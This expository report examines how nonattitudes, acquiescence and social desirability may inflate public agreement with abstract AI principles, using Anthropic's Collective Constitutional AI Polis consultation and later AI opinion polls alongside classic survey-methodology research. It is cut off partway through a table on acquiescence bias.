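# Nonattitudes, acquiescence and social desirability in public support for abstract AI principles

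## What do AI consultations ask people, and how much agreement do they find?

Nonattitudes, acquiescence and social desirability are three reasons a survey answer may not reflect an opinion. A nonattitude is an answer from someone who had no view before being asked. Acquiescence is the tendency to answer "agree", "yes" or "true" whatever the statement says. Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good, to others or to themselves. Survey researchers have known about such effects since the 1960s. They now matter for artificial intelligence too, because some developers ask the public what rules their systems should follow, and at least one has trained a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) on the results.

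Most people who vote on the statement "AI should be unbiased" agree with it, and a developer could take that as an instruction. But one voter may want a chatbot to give every political party equal space, another may want it to correct for old prejudices, and plenty of others may never have thought about the issue before seeing the statement. Whether the developer can learn anything from their agreement depends on how many voters there are of each kind, which in turn depends a good deal on what the consultation asked and how it counted the answers.

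### The 2023 experiment

In 2023, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbots, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, ran an experiment that used public votes in training a model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. Anthropic trained its models with a method it calls Constitutional AI, which uses a written list of principles, the constitution. For each prompt in a large collection, a grader model compares two possible responses and picks the one that fits a principle better, and these choices steer the training. Anthropic's employees had compiled the list then in use, and the experiment replaced it with one from the public.

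PureSpectrum, a survey company, recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography. Candidates first answered two multiple-choice questions: which topics they had discussed with friends or family in the last month, and what kinds of news article they had read in the last four months. Only people who selected generative AI both times could take part. The team added this filter because pilots without one had gone badly. Anthropic's own account of the project, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), reproduces an incoherent pilot entry that begins "The first time you have a chance at the top is the second one".

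The filter tested whether people had come across the subject, not whether they had a view on it. Somebody can read about ChatGPT every week and never consider how a chatbot should answer a legal question. Still, the filter probably removed many people with nothing to say, so the adult population would presumably have given more empty answers than this sample did. Huang and colleagues expected the filter to cause little distortion because 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it by March 2023. But that figure includes people who had only heard of ChatGPT, whereas the filter required a recent conversation and a recent article on the subject.

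People who got through saw the invitation "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" and an explanation that AI researchers would train a chatbot on the outcome. They then voted on a modified version of Polis, an open-source website for collecting opinions from large groups. Polis presents one statement at a time, and participants choose "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure". They can also write statements for others to vote on. In this version, before writing any, they had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, which reduced duplicates and nonsense.

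The team added 21 seed statements so that the first participants had something to vote on. Seven came from principles in Anthropic's existing constitution. Some were uncontroversial ("The AI should not be threatening or aggressive"), and others took a side ("The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities"). Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that the seeds made a material difference to the outcome. A rough check supports them, since nine of the 21 are recognisable in the final list, alone or merged with others, which is no better than the rate for statements in general. The seeds may still have influenced the form of participants' statements, because their stated purpose was to show what a proper contribution looks like, and the model they gave was a single general sentence beginning "The AI should".

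Participants contributed 1,127 statements. The Collective Intelligence Project moderated them alone, using criteria it had set with Anthropic beforehand, and kept 275. Moderators removed duplicate, nonsensical, hateful and unintelligible statements. They also removed statements that could not be implemented by training on principles, including some definite opinions that people could easily dispute, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". Where possible, they rewrote statements instead of deleting them, changing "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users."

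The 1,002 participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. Huang and colleagues report an average of 34, and the gap may come from participants whom the team later removed as invalid. On either figure, a typical person voted on about one in seven or eight of the 275 statements. Each statement received at most about 139 votes on average, the size of a fairly small poll.

### How Polis turns votes into a score

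Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe the method in *Polis*. The software builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and records an agree vote as +1, a disagree vote as −1 and a pass as 0. If a participant never saw a statement, the software fills in the average of the votes that statement received. It then uses principal components analysis to reduce the table to a two-dimensional map, on which people who vote alike lie close together, and divides the map into two to five clusters, which are the opinion groups. The 2023 experiment produced two opinion groups.

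Group-aware consensus, or GAC, is the score that decided which statements Anthropic used. For a statement $s$ and a set of opinion groups $G$ it is

$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g\in G}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$

that is, the estimated chance of agreement in each group, multiplied together. The result lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying protects small groups. Suppose 900 people form one group and 95 per cent of them agree with a statement, while only 20 per cent agree in a second group of 100. Overall support is 87.5 per cent, but the GAC is 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. If both groups had agreed at 87.5 per cent, the score would have been 0.77.

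A GAC score is usually lower than the agreement rate in each group because it multiplies those rates together. If two groups agree at the same rate, that rate is the square root of the score, so 0.81 means 90 per cent agreement in each. The score also falls as groups are added. Agreement of 85 per cent in every group gives 0.72 with two groups and 0.61 with three, so comparing GAC values across consultations requires knowing how many groups each one had.

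Small and colleagues estimate the chance of agreement in a group as

$P=\dfrac{1+N_{\text{agree}}}{2+N}$

where $N$ is the number of votes that the group cast on the statement. Two things follow. The 1 and the 2 pull the estimate towards one half when votes are few. If everybody agrees but each of two groups has cast only four votes, the score is 0.69; with five votes each it is 0.73, and with 48 it is 0.96.

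$N$ counts every vote, including passes, so a statement with 85 agrees and 15 disagrees gets the same score as one with 85 agrees and 15 passes. A participant with no view who passes therefore lowers the score as much as an opponent would. If the same participant presses "Agree" instead, the score rises as much as it would for a supporter's vote.

Passes also affect what people get to see. Polis chooses the next statement at random, but with weights, and Small and colleagues give the weight as

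$\left[P(\text{agree})\cdot(1-P(\text{pass}))\cdot(1+E)\cdot(1+2^{3-N/5})\right]^2$

Here $E$ measures how far a statement separates people on the map, and the last factor gives new statements a boost that fades as votes arrive. Because of the square, a statement on which half the voters pass gets only a quarter of the weight it would have with no passes, other things equal. This is a sensible way to use people's time, but it makes it harder to learn where the public has no opinion, because statements that puzzle people get fewer votes and participants spend most of their session on statements that others have already approved.

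An older Polis consultation shows how much agreement can depend on wording. In 2015, the Taiwanese process vTaiwan used Polis to discuss whether and how Uber should operate there. After moderation, 1,238 participants and 98 comments remained, and the participants fell into a group for Uber and a group against it. Small and colleagues noticed that several topics with majority support became divisive when framed differently. The two groups agreed that fair regulation is important and that safety is a top priority, but disagreed on whether Uber was already sufficiently regulated and whether its drivers were safer. Small and colleagues reasonably take this as a point in favour of letting participants write the statements, but it also means that a statement can rise in the consensus ranking by leaving out the part people disagree about.

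### From scores to training principles

The 275 participant-submitted statements in the 2023 experiment had a mean GAC of 0.64 and a median of 0.70, with a range from 0.04 to 0.96. If two groups agree at the same rate, a score of 0.70 means that about 84 per cent of each group agreed with the statement, while 0.96 means 98 per cent and 0.04 means 20 per cent.

Huang and colleagues also computed a polarisation index, which is one minus the absolute gap between the share of agrees and the share of disagrees. It is 0 when everyone votes the same way and 1 when the two sides are equal. The median was 0.25. An adjusted version, which multiplies the index by the share of votes that were not passes, had a median of 0.23. Comparing two medians gives only a rough estimate, but the small difference suggests that passes made up something like 4 to 12 per cent of the votes on a typical statement. That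 is a small share, given that some of the questions were quite obscure ones about software. Either the screening worked very well or a fair number of people without a view did not use the pass button.

Huang and colleagues read these figures as a sign of common ground that could guide how developers train AI systems. They may be right, but the figures would look much the same whether the public had firm, compatible views or had been given a long series of statements that are hard to disagree with.

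The team chose the cut-off for inclusion to match the number of ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, rather than by deciding how much agreement was enough. That constitution had 58 principles, in which the team counted 95 distinct ideas. To keep the training comparable, the team added public statements in order of GAC score, from the highest down, until they also contained 95 ideas. The last statement included scored 0.723, equivalent to about 85 per cent agreement in each of two groups that agree at the same rate. The median score was 0.70, so fewer than half of the 275 statements were included.

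The cut-off is less precise than its three decimal places suggest. With 70 votes in each group (half of the 139 above) and 85 per cent agreement, sampling error alone gives the score a 95 per cent interval of roughly plus or minus 0.10. The median statement lies well inside that interval, so chance partly determined which principles near the cut-off made the list. Chance hardly mattered for the principles near the top.

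After the votes and before training, the team merged statements it judged near-duplicates, several of them about bias, and reworded each one as an instruction for the grader model. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* lists the resulting 75 principles beside the company's own 58. About half the concepts overlap. Some of the public principles are quite specific, such as the one about not letting users trick the system by claiming it is in training mode. Others ask for the response with "the most good qualities", or the most "worthwhile" or "acceptable" one.

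The team tried to change as little as possible, but the rewording produced a principle that participants had not voted on. "AI should be respectful" sets a minimum, while "most respectful" asks for as much respect as possible. Someone may want a chatbot to be respectful and still prefer the blunter of two respectful answers.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse which statements people tended to pass on, though they published the data so that others could. They also acknowledge that they did not weight the principles, even though some are likely to matter more to people than others, or resolve conflicts between them. For example, they put "as helpful to the user as possible" and "as law abiding as possible" in the same list and left the trade-off to the model.

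They add that participants saw no examples of model behaviour, which might have tied the abstract principles to outcomes, and that people may agree on a principle but disagree on how to apply it. All of this appears under limitations and future work, though it could just as well have appeared beside the consensus figures, because it affects how those figures can be interpreted.

### Consultations since 2023

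OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) examined whether the public agreed with the Model Spec, the company's published document on how its models should behave. OpenAI recruited a little over 1,000 people living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, all able to read English. Each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on which reasonable people might want different answers. Each prompt came with four responses, three that OpenAI had generated to cover a range of realistic opinions and one from its model GPT-4o. Participants ranked the four, explained their choice, scored ready-made criteria and wrote some of their own, all without being shown the Model Spec.

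To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI built the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that ranks the same four responses according to the document. People agreed with the ranker about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

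OpenAI's 80 per cent is hardly comparable with the 85 per cent Polis cut-off, because a Polis score counts approvals of a sentence, while OpenAI's figure counts matches between a person's ranking of concrete answers and a machine's. If it counts pairs of responses, as is usual with rankings, random ranking would produce 50 per cent agreement, and OpenAI gives no such baseline.

The ranker's results also depend on how the model interprets the Spec. OpenAI notes that it had already trained the underlying model on human preference data, which probably influences that interpretation. A model trained this way will tend to agree with people, whatever the Spec says. OpenAI also notes that it never took its final proposals back to the participants, and that participants judged each case without weighing one principle against another.

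The format's large advantage here is that participants must rank four responses, so even someone who always says yes cannot approve of them all. People without a view can still answer, by ranking at random or putting the longest response first, but their answers then spread out and lower the agreement, whereas in Polis they could raise it.

In a follow-up that reused the same prompts, OpenAI had participants rate six criteria for each prompt from −10 to 10. The sign shows whether the participant thought the response should have the feature or avoid it, and the size shows how much they cared. The 2023 experiment lacked this weighting by importance, but participants can still give a high rating to every criterion that sounds good.

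*Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a much larger exercise, an AI developer's opinion survey of the general public. The polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025, mostly by asking them to choose among options or rate them. Each respondent picked three hopes for AI from a list of 17, and 48 per cent chose the most popular, curing diseases such as cancer. Respondents also picked three measures that would best make sure AI develops in humanity's interest. Legal liability for AI companies was chosen by 47 per cent, putting safety before growth by 44 per cent, and independent watchdogs with real power by 29 per cent.

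These shares are far below the 85 or 98 per cent for the Polis statements, largely because of the format. With 17 options and three picks, the average option gets 18 per cent whatever people believe, so a low share does not show that people reject an idea. The survey does show an order of priority, which a list of approved principles cannot. It also included a question closer to the usual kind of poll question, on which 71 per cent, including 79 per cent of Democrats and 68 per cent of Republicans, said that government should be involved in developing and regulating AI. That is a clear majority, but a much larger share of people gave other answers than did so for the statements at the top of the Polis ranking.

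Ordinary polls still ask people whether they agree with statements about AI. *Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots*, a policy brief, reports that 67 per cent of Canadians agreed that frequent chatbot use interferes with the emotional and social development of young people, while 6 per cent disagreed. Agreement outnumbered disagreement by about eleven to one even though more than a quarter of the sample took neither side, so a lopsided ratio can coexist with a large group who neither agree nor disagree. The statement is a claim about harm rather than a rule for AI systems, so it is only loosely comparable to "AI should be unbiased".

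### Five things that "agree" may express

Suppose that five participants in a Polis session all press "Agree" under "AI should be unbiased".

One of them has a definite view that a chatbot should set out both sides of the abortion debate at equal length and never show its own preference. This rules out behaviour that other people would accept or even want. A developer could train on a view of this kind, which can be called a contentful attitude.

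Another participant has a vague view. He has disliked prejudice for years and would say so again next month. But he could not say whether a hiring program is unbiased if it picks equal numbers of men and women, or if it ignores sex altogether. His vote is sincere, yet it gives almost no guidance on what the system should do.

The third person had no view until she read the statement. She could have passed, but she pressed "Agree" because the statement seemed fine and she still had a dozen votes to go before she reached 30. Her answer is a nonattitude. The fourth person agreed out of habit, and there is a fair chance he would also have agreed if the statement had said that AI should be free to take sides.

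The last participant wants to give the answer a good person would give. Even if Polis votes are anonymous, people like to think well of themselves, and pressing "Disagree" on this statement feels like voting for bias.

Real people mix these motives, and someone may vaguely dislike prejudice and also want to be seen disliking it. But the Polis table records each of the five as a +1, and each raises the statement's GAC by the same amount.

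## What is a nonattitude, and do people have them about AI principles?

Philip Converse, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, argued in 1964 that large parts of the American electorate had no real opinion on issues politicians had fought over for years, and that many of these people answered survey questions anyway. For example, a respondent might press "Agree" under a statement she has never thought about. Respondents who have a view on a statement are called holders, and those who answer without one are called non-holders. A single survey cannot separate the two groups, but Converse had data in which the same people had answered the same questions three times.

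### Three interviews in four years

The University of Michigan's Survey Research Center ran a panel study that asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reviews the dispute that followed and reproduces the interviewers' instructions. Interviewers told people that nobody expected them to have an opinion on everything, and asked whether they had one on each issue before asking what it was. Anyone who took a side had therefore passed up an easy chance to say they had no opinion.

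On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side when asked again two years later, compared with the 10 expected by chance. Converse estimated that 18 in 20 members of Congress would have done so, but he had no repeat interviews with them and inferred the figure from how well their survey answers matched their votes.

Opinions on school desegregation were more stable than opinions on foreign aid, and the least stable answers were about whether the government should leave "things like electric power and housing" to private businessmen. Converse thought people had trouble forming a stable opinion on this question because it did not make clear who would gain and who would lose. The statement "AI should be unbiased" does not make this clear either.

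Converse had two reasons to doubt that people had simply changed their minds. First, the totals hardly moved, so a great many changes in one direction would have had to cancel out almost exactly against changes in the other. Second, if everybody's opinion drifted at the same pace, a correlation of 0.4 over two years would shrink to about 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 over four, but the answers from 1956 predicted those of 1960 as well as the answers from 1958 did. That pattern would arise if some people never changed their opinion and the rest answered at random each time, because the correlation would then depend only on the share of people with fixed opinions, however long the gap between interviews.

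If 30 of 100 people hold a real opinion and the other 70 answer by flipping a coin, 35 of the coin-flippers should switch sides at the second interview. The other 65 people give the same answer twice, matching the 13 in 20 that Converse found. They are the 30 with real opinions and 35 coin-flippers who repeated their answer by chance. At the third interview, the switchers' answers should be unrelated to their previous ones, while the correlation among the stayers should be 30/65, or 0.46. Converse ran this test on the power and housing question. For his data, the model predicted correlations of 0 for the switchers and 0.47 for the stayers, and he found 0.004 and 0.49.

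The other questions fitted less well, which Converse attributed to a small number of people who really had changed their minds. On power and housing, he concluded that fewer than 20 per cent of the electorate had a genuine opinion. The example above gives a similar figure. According to Smith, Converse put the share who admitted having no opinion on this question at 29 to 35 per cent, depending on whether he counted the undecided. If 35 per cent admitted having none and three in ten of the rest had a genuine opinion, then about 20 per cent of everyone had one. On this reckoning, more people answered without a genuine opinion than admitted having none.

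### Were the questions at fault?

Achen (1975) reached the opposite conclusion. When he allowed for vagueness in the questions and response categories, he found that it explained nearly all the inconsistency in respondents' answers.

Converse's test does not settle the matter, because its results could also arise if everybody leans toward yes or no but the questions are so vague that people follow their leaning only part of the time. One person might say yes nine times in ten, another six times in ten. Whatever their leaning, people who switch are as likely to have gone from yes to no as from no to yes, because both sequences contain one yes and one no. The direction of the switch therefore doesn't reveal their leaning, and their next answers will be uncorrelated with their last ones, as in Converse's model. If the two sides are about equal in size, the stayers' correlation is the same as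 well. Converse conceded in a note that such leanings could describe the power and housing data, but he dismissed the idea as absurd because he thought it required the question to draw firm answers from one class of people and leave everyone else perfectly conflicted. In fact, the arithmetic works with any spread of leanings, including ordinary ones.

So we need other evidence. Converse looked for people who had brought up an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview, and their answers on that issue were much more stable, which suggests that the questions worked for people who cared. But Achen and another political scientist, Robert Erikson, found that consistency was unrelated to education, political interest or political knowledge, and Smith essentially agreed after repeating the analysis. General interest in politics may be a poor guide to whether someone has a view on electric power,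 though. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who ran many experiments on question wording, found in telephone panels that people who thought a particular issue was important gave more consistent answers about it.

Smith also checked whether the switchers' answers fitted with their other opinions, which random answers should not do. Among people who stayed on the same side on power and housing, the average association with four other domestic questions was 0.45 in 1956 and 0.41 in 1958. Among switchers it was 0.09 and 0.13. This is close to the zero that Converse's model predicts, and is probably the best evidence in his favour.

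Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder took up Achen's side in 2008. They argued that opinions look stable once researchers average several questions on a subject, since the errors in single questions then cancel out. This is sound practice, but a stable average does not prove that most people have opinions. Suppose that a share $h$ of people hold a firm view that decides their answers to all $k$ questions, and everyone else flips a coin on each. The correlation between the averages from two interviews is

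$r_k=\dfrac{h}{h+(1-h)/k}$

If 30 per cent of respondents hold a view and the rest answer at random, the correlation is 0.30 with one question and 0.81 with the average of ten, although 70 per cent still have no view. The averages of those who answer at random fall near the middle, where they hardly affect the correlation. Averaging is also of limited use to a developer who wants to train on one particular statement, because the average shows a general leaning rather than a view on that statement.

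Alwin and Krosnick, in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, estimated the reliability of 96 attitude questions from five national surveys that interviewed people three times. They found that questions with more response options tended to be more reliable, and Polis offers only three.

The most direct test of the bad-question theory is Jenke and King's *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (2026), which asked people the same question twice in one survey, a few minutes apart, with several similar questions in between. Most were conjoint questions, which ask people to choose between two options, such as two candidates with randomly chosen features. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23.0 per cent of respondents changed their answer. In an earlier study with this design, none of the 9,472 respondents mentioned seeing a repeat.

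That figure could mean that 46 per cent of people answer at random while the rest never change their answers, or that everybody has a preference and follows it about 87 per cent of the time. Jenke and King tested whether better wording would help by comparing four questions from a long-running American election study with improved versions. The changes included labelling the answers and splitting a question that had asked two things at once. None of the four revisions changed the amount of instability significantly. Achen blamed vague questions in general, so four revisions do not refute him, but they make it harder to believe that careful wording would remove most of the inconsistency.

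### Several half-opinions at once

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, thought both sides were wrong to assume that a person has either one opinion on an issue or none. In their account, most people hold several considerations, or reasons to favour one side of an issue or the other, many of which conflict. A survey question brings some of these to mind, and people answer from those. Which ones come up depends partly on chance and partly on what the person has just heard or read.

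They illustrate the problem with a 1980 American panel survey that asked people the same questions in January and June. Only 45 to 55 per cent gave the same answer both times, when about 30 per cent would have done so by chance. They also borrow a case from the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild, who interviewed 28 people at length about equality. One man could not decide whether the government should guarantee incomes, because he thought the rich mostly undeserving but was also angry at welfare cheats. If a survey had asked him a yes-or-no question twice, he might well have given two different answers, and Converse's method would then have classed him as having no attitude on the subject despite his strong feelings about it.

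An earlier question can also shift the answers of a whole sample by bringing a consideration to mind. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman cite, 37 per cent of respondents said they would allow communist reporters into the United States. In another random group, which was first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, 73 per cent said so. Presumably few people had a settled view on admitting communist reporters, but many had a sense of fair play, and the earlier question brought it to mind.

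Jenke and King tested whether the preceding question was what made answers unstable. They put the same prompt before the question both times they asked it, so that the same ideas would be fresh, and the instability barely changed. This is evidence against the preceding question being the main cause, but people may still answer from whatever comes to mind, and Jenke and King allow for this as one source of the randomness they found. In a further set of studies, they told respondents that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country, then asked them to vote for four offices. The sensible choice is A every time, but 45 per cent did something else in the first study, and the average over eight studies was about half. They conclude that some randomness is inherent in human choice.

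People who know which option is better also give inconsistent answers, which weakens Converse's inference that inconsistent answers show a lack of opinion. This is weaker evidence about whether a given person had an opinion before the survey. Jenke and King reject mass nonattitudes mainly because decades of surveys have produced systematic results on major issues, but they accept that everyone lacks a preference about something. People are much more likely to lack a preference about how a chatbot should handle a request for legal advice than about the issues in a presidential campaign.

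Smith complains, with some justice, that Converse never settled where to draw the line between an attitude and a nonattitude. Converse's descriptions cover people who do not understand the question, people who understand it but do not care, and apparently also people who form a sincere opinion on the spot. Smith prefers to think of a continuum. In this report, a sincere opinion formed on the spot counts as a nonattitude because the person had no view beforehand. Such an answer may still be informative, but probably more about the person's general values than about AI.

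### Opinions on laws that do not exist

However the panel is interpreted, researchers have found that some people give opinions they did not already hold. In a 1980 study, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about a Public Affairs Act that the researchers had made up. According to Smith, 33 per cent took sides. Schuman and Presser asked a national sample about two real but extremely obscure pieces of legislation, and between 26 and 31 per cent offered opinions.

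Most of these people had some reason for their answers. One of the obscure laws was the Monetary Control Act, and many respondents inferred from the name that it was meant to control inflation. They opposed inflation, so they supported the Act, which in fact dealt with bank regulation. Smith reports that other people favour the middle option or the positive one, or look for the answer they think is proper. These habits matter for AI consultations because they can push people who have no attitude in one direction. Random answers would split between the two sides, so they could not produce near-unanimity on their own.

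Someone reading "AI should be unbiased" can work out a meaning even more easily than someone reading "Monetary Control Act". A reader who is against prejudice agrees because the statement seems to be against it too. Unlike the Act's supporters, this reader has not misread anything. But Smith suggests that, in a similar case, a respondent may have an attitude towards government or spending but none towards the policy in question. Similarly, this reader may have an attitude towards prejudice but none towards what a chatbot should do.

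People can have a view on something they know little about. Smith points out that a free-market conservative can oppose raising the minimum wage without knowing what it is. Still, a 1970s Gallup poll gives reason for caution about approval of worthy-sounding goals. In that poll, 96 per cent of Americans had an opinion on how important it was to balance the federal budget, but 25 per cent did not know whether it was balanced. Of those who considered a balanced budget very important, 65 per cent knew that it was not balanced, compared with 85 per cent of those who considered it unimportant. Smith suspects that people with little knowledge or feeling on the matter may have seen "important" as the proper answer.

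An obvious remedy is to let people say that they have no opinion. Researchers test this with a split-ballot experiment, in which random groups get different versions of a question. When Schuman and Presser added an explicit "don't know" option, the share choosing it typically rose by 20 to 25 percentage points. In a similar experiment in the 1978 General Social Survey, a large American study, researchers asked people to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. The share who said they did not know was 4.7 per cent without the option and 22.4 per cent with it.

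Jon Krosnick and colleagues argued in 2002 that the no-opinion option also attracts people who do have views but would rather skip the work of reporting them. It may therefore be wrong to conclude that about a fifth of respondents have no view and would otherwise have made one up. Smith had collected evidence that points the same way. In a national survey on wind energy, interviewers judged that 45 per cent of the "don't know" answers came from people who were torn between the alternatives. In the 1956 interviews, about 34 per cent of the people who took no side had chosen "not sure, it depends", and 61 per cent had said they had no opinion. Converse recognised the difference between being torn and having no opinion in his 1970 paper on nonattitudes, but his model treated both groups as having no view.

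On Polis, a "Pass / Unsure" vote may mean that the voter has never thought about the matter, sees good arguments on both sides, or wants to get to the next statement. So the low pass rate in the 2023 experiment doesn't show how many people lacked an attitude, because it includes some people who had one and misses everyone without one who pressed "Agree".

### What people know about AI

Recent survey results are compatible with many people having nonattitudes about AI. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed representative samples in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They asked how language models work and offered a reward for correct answers. The options were prediction, a fixed set of rules, or an intelligence that replicates the human brain. Only 24 per cent chose prediction, fewer than the third expected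 from guessing. A score below chance suggests that some people held a mistaken idea of how these systems work, though many of the others may have been guessing. Such a mistake could affect how people understand a statement like "AI should be unbiased", since someone who imagines a fixed set of rules may think that removing bias means deleting the bad ones.

The same survey shows how a question's format can conceal a lack of opinion. When asked how AI would affect the number of jobs, 66 per cent of respondents predicted a fall and 24 per cent a rise, so nine in ten chose a direction. But when asked to describe in their own words how automation and AI were likely to affect the labour market, 30 per cent said they did not know or wrote something that could not be classified. Some of them may just not have wanted to type an answer, but probably some of the nine in ten chose a direction only because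 they were asked for one.

However, reading a political statement shifted their opinions only modestly. Among respondents who read no statement, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. A short statement warning about automation and AI raised that share by 6.7 points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points. If most people had been making up their answers from the last thing they had read, the gap between those who read the warning and those who read the optimistic statement should have been much larger than nine points.

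A Massachusetts poll shows how support from people who know little can be misread. MassINC Polling Group's *Anthropic AI Survey* (2026), paid for by Anthropic, covered 1,264 registered voters in the state between 23 June and 1 July. Asked about lawmakers' efforts to create safety rules for powerful AI systems, 81 per cent had heard "not very much" (47 per cent) or "nothing at all" (34 per cent). The next question, which began "Based on what you know", described a proposal to make the largest AI companies assess catastrophic risks, publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state's Attorney General, with penalties for failing to comply. On this proposal, 75 per cent were in favour, 13 per cent were against and 12 per cent did not know or refused to answer. Even if everyone who had heard more was in favour, 56 per cent of the sample had heard little or nothing and still supported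 the proposal.

Respondents who had never heard of the proposal may still have had an attitude towards it. The question told them what it contained, and a voter may have believed for decades that companies with dangerous products should report accidents. Other answers suggest a view of that kind. When asked to choose, 59 per cent wanted government to oversee companies whose models create serious risks, and 23 per cent preferred to leave safety to the companies. People also distinguished between proposals. In the same survey, with the same answer options, 50 per cent supported a fund for AI companies and research and 31 per cent opposed it. If people had simply supported whatever the interviewer described, the results for the two proposals would have been closer.

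That defence does not account for all of the 75 per cent. The description listed nuclear harms and mass casualties, and the poll's sponsor, which would probably be subject to the rules, had an interest in how the pollster described them. Still, the poll shows that people can have a view on a bill's contents without having heard of the bill. The same goes for AI principles, since someone who has never considered whether AI should be truthful may have a clear view about lying.

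The poll also helps explain what people mean by "don't know". When asked whether they were more excited or more concerned about AI, 19 per cent would not choose, and MassINC Polling Group asked them why. The most common answer, from 28 per cent of this group, was that they saw both good and bad, while 21 per cent said they did not know enough. Many of the rest gave specific worries, such as job losses. A developer who assumed this group had no opinions would be wrong about many of them.

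Respondents tend to express uncertainty when a question is about a specific policy instrument. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), commissioned in February by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, questioned 1,976 American adults during a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War. Of these, 56 per cent had heard little or nothing about the dispute. Twenty per cent were unsure whether the government should use emergency laws to force an AI company to comply, and 30 per cent were unsure about designating a company a supply chain risk. Yet 79 per cent said that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. People can reasonably be sure of a principle and unsure of a legal tool, but a consultation that includes only principles will record very little of that uncertainty.

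This evidence makes it likely that many people have nonattitudes about AI principles, in the strict sense that they had not considered the rule before reading it. The fictitious-law studies and the "don't know" experiments suggest that roughly a fifth to a third of respondents have nonattitudes on obscure matters. Neither figure applies directly to a plain sentence about bias, which is far easier to understand, and Converse's 80 per cent applies even less well.

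Each of these AI polls questioned its respondents once, so they cannot show whether the same people would give the same answers later. Repeating Converse's panel would also reveal less about near-unanimous statements than the original did about electric power. If every respondent had a 95 per cent chance of agreeing, regardless of any opinion, about 90 per cent would give the same answer twice. The people who disagreed would be more informative. Out of 1,000 respondents, 50 would disagree the first time. Most of them would disagree again if they meant it, but only two or three would if their answers were noise.

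## How much agreement does the agree/disagree format add?

Acquiescence raises measured agreement because it leads people without a view to agree out of habit. If they answered at random, they would pull agreement with a popular statement down towards 50 per cent. Researchers usually measure acquiescence by giving a different random group a reversed statement, which has the opposite meaning. If 80 per cent of one group agree with a statement, about 80 per cent of the other group should disagree with its opposite. If only 60 per cent do, some people have probably agreed out of habit.

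### Why some people agree with almost anything

Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, count more than a hundred studies in which some respondents tended to agree with almost any assertion. They describe three explanations, each with some supporting evidence. One is that people with an agreeable temperament say yes out of politeness, to avoid friction. Another is that a bare statement followed by "agree or disagree" can look like the researcher's own opinion, and respondents who feel lower in status than the researcher may defer to it.

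The remaining explanation is satisficing, which means settling for an answer that is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon coined the term in the 1950s, and Jon Krosnick applied it to survey answers in 1991. Answering a question well takes effort, and some people stop early. Saris and colleagues explain that people tend to look for evidence that an idea is true before they look for evidence that it is false, so stopping early leads to "agree" more often than "disagree".

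Suppose a hurried survey respondent sees "AI should be cautious about giving medical advice". To judge it properly, she would have to weigh cases where caution protects someone against cases where it leaves a sick person without help. She starts with cases that fit the statement, thinks of a chatbot recommending the wrong dose, and stops there because she has a good reason to agree. If she had seen "AI should give medical advice freely", she might have thought first of someone who can't afford a doctor, and agreed with that too. Both answers would have been sincere. This is close to Zaller and Feldman's account, in which people answer from whatever considerations come to mind, except that here the wording of the statement determines which ones come first.

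A YouGov poll of 1,000 US adult citizens in April 2023 shows how naming an idea brings reasons to mind. When asked about the possible end of the human race in general, 43 per cent were at least somewhat concerned, but when asked about particular causes, 66 per cent were concerned that nuclear weapons would bring it about. Anyone worried that nuclear weapons will end the human race ought to be worried about its end in general, so many people had evidently not thought of nuclear weapons until the pollsters mentioned them. These weren't agree/disagree questions, so they illustrate the one-sided search for reasons and not the habit of saying yes.

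The three explanations lead to different expectations about online surveys. Politeness and deference should matter less when there is no interviewer to offend or impress. Satisficing should matter at least as much, because nobody is there to keep the respondent's attention. If satisficing is the main cause, acquiescence should also be worse when questions are hard or unfamiliar and when respondents don't care much about them.

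### Opposite versions of the same claim

Hill and Roberts (2021), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, asked 53 questions in six online surveys in the United States and China, and wrote a reversed version of each. For example, some respondents saw "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" and others saw "Pope Francis DID NOT endorse Donald Trump". Each respondent got a random version of each question. Hill and Roberts counted people as believing a claim if they agreed with it or rejected its opposite, and counted "don't know" as not believing it. On 52 of the 53 questions, more people appeared to believe the claim when shown the claim itself than when shown its opposite.

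Some of the gaps in their American survey of December 2020 were very large:

| Claim | Agreed with the claim | Rejected its opposite | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The FBI director told Congress about newly found emails on Hillary Clinton's server | 64% | 22% | 42 |
| He later said that a newer batch had changed his conclusion on charging her | 44% | 11% | 33 |
| Presidential candidates should accept the outcome even if they narrowly lose | 80% | 52% | 28 |
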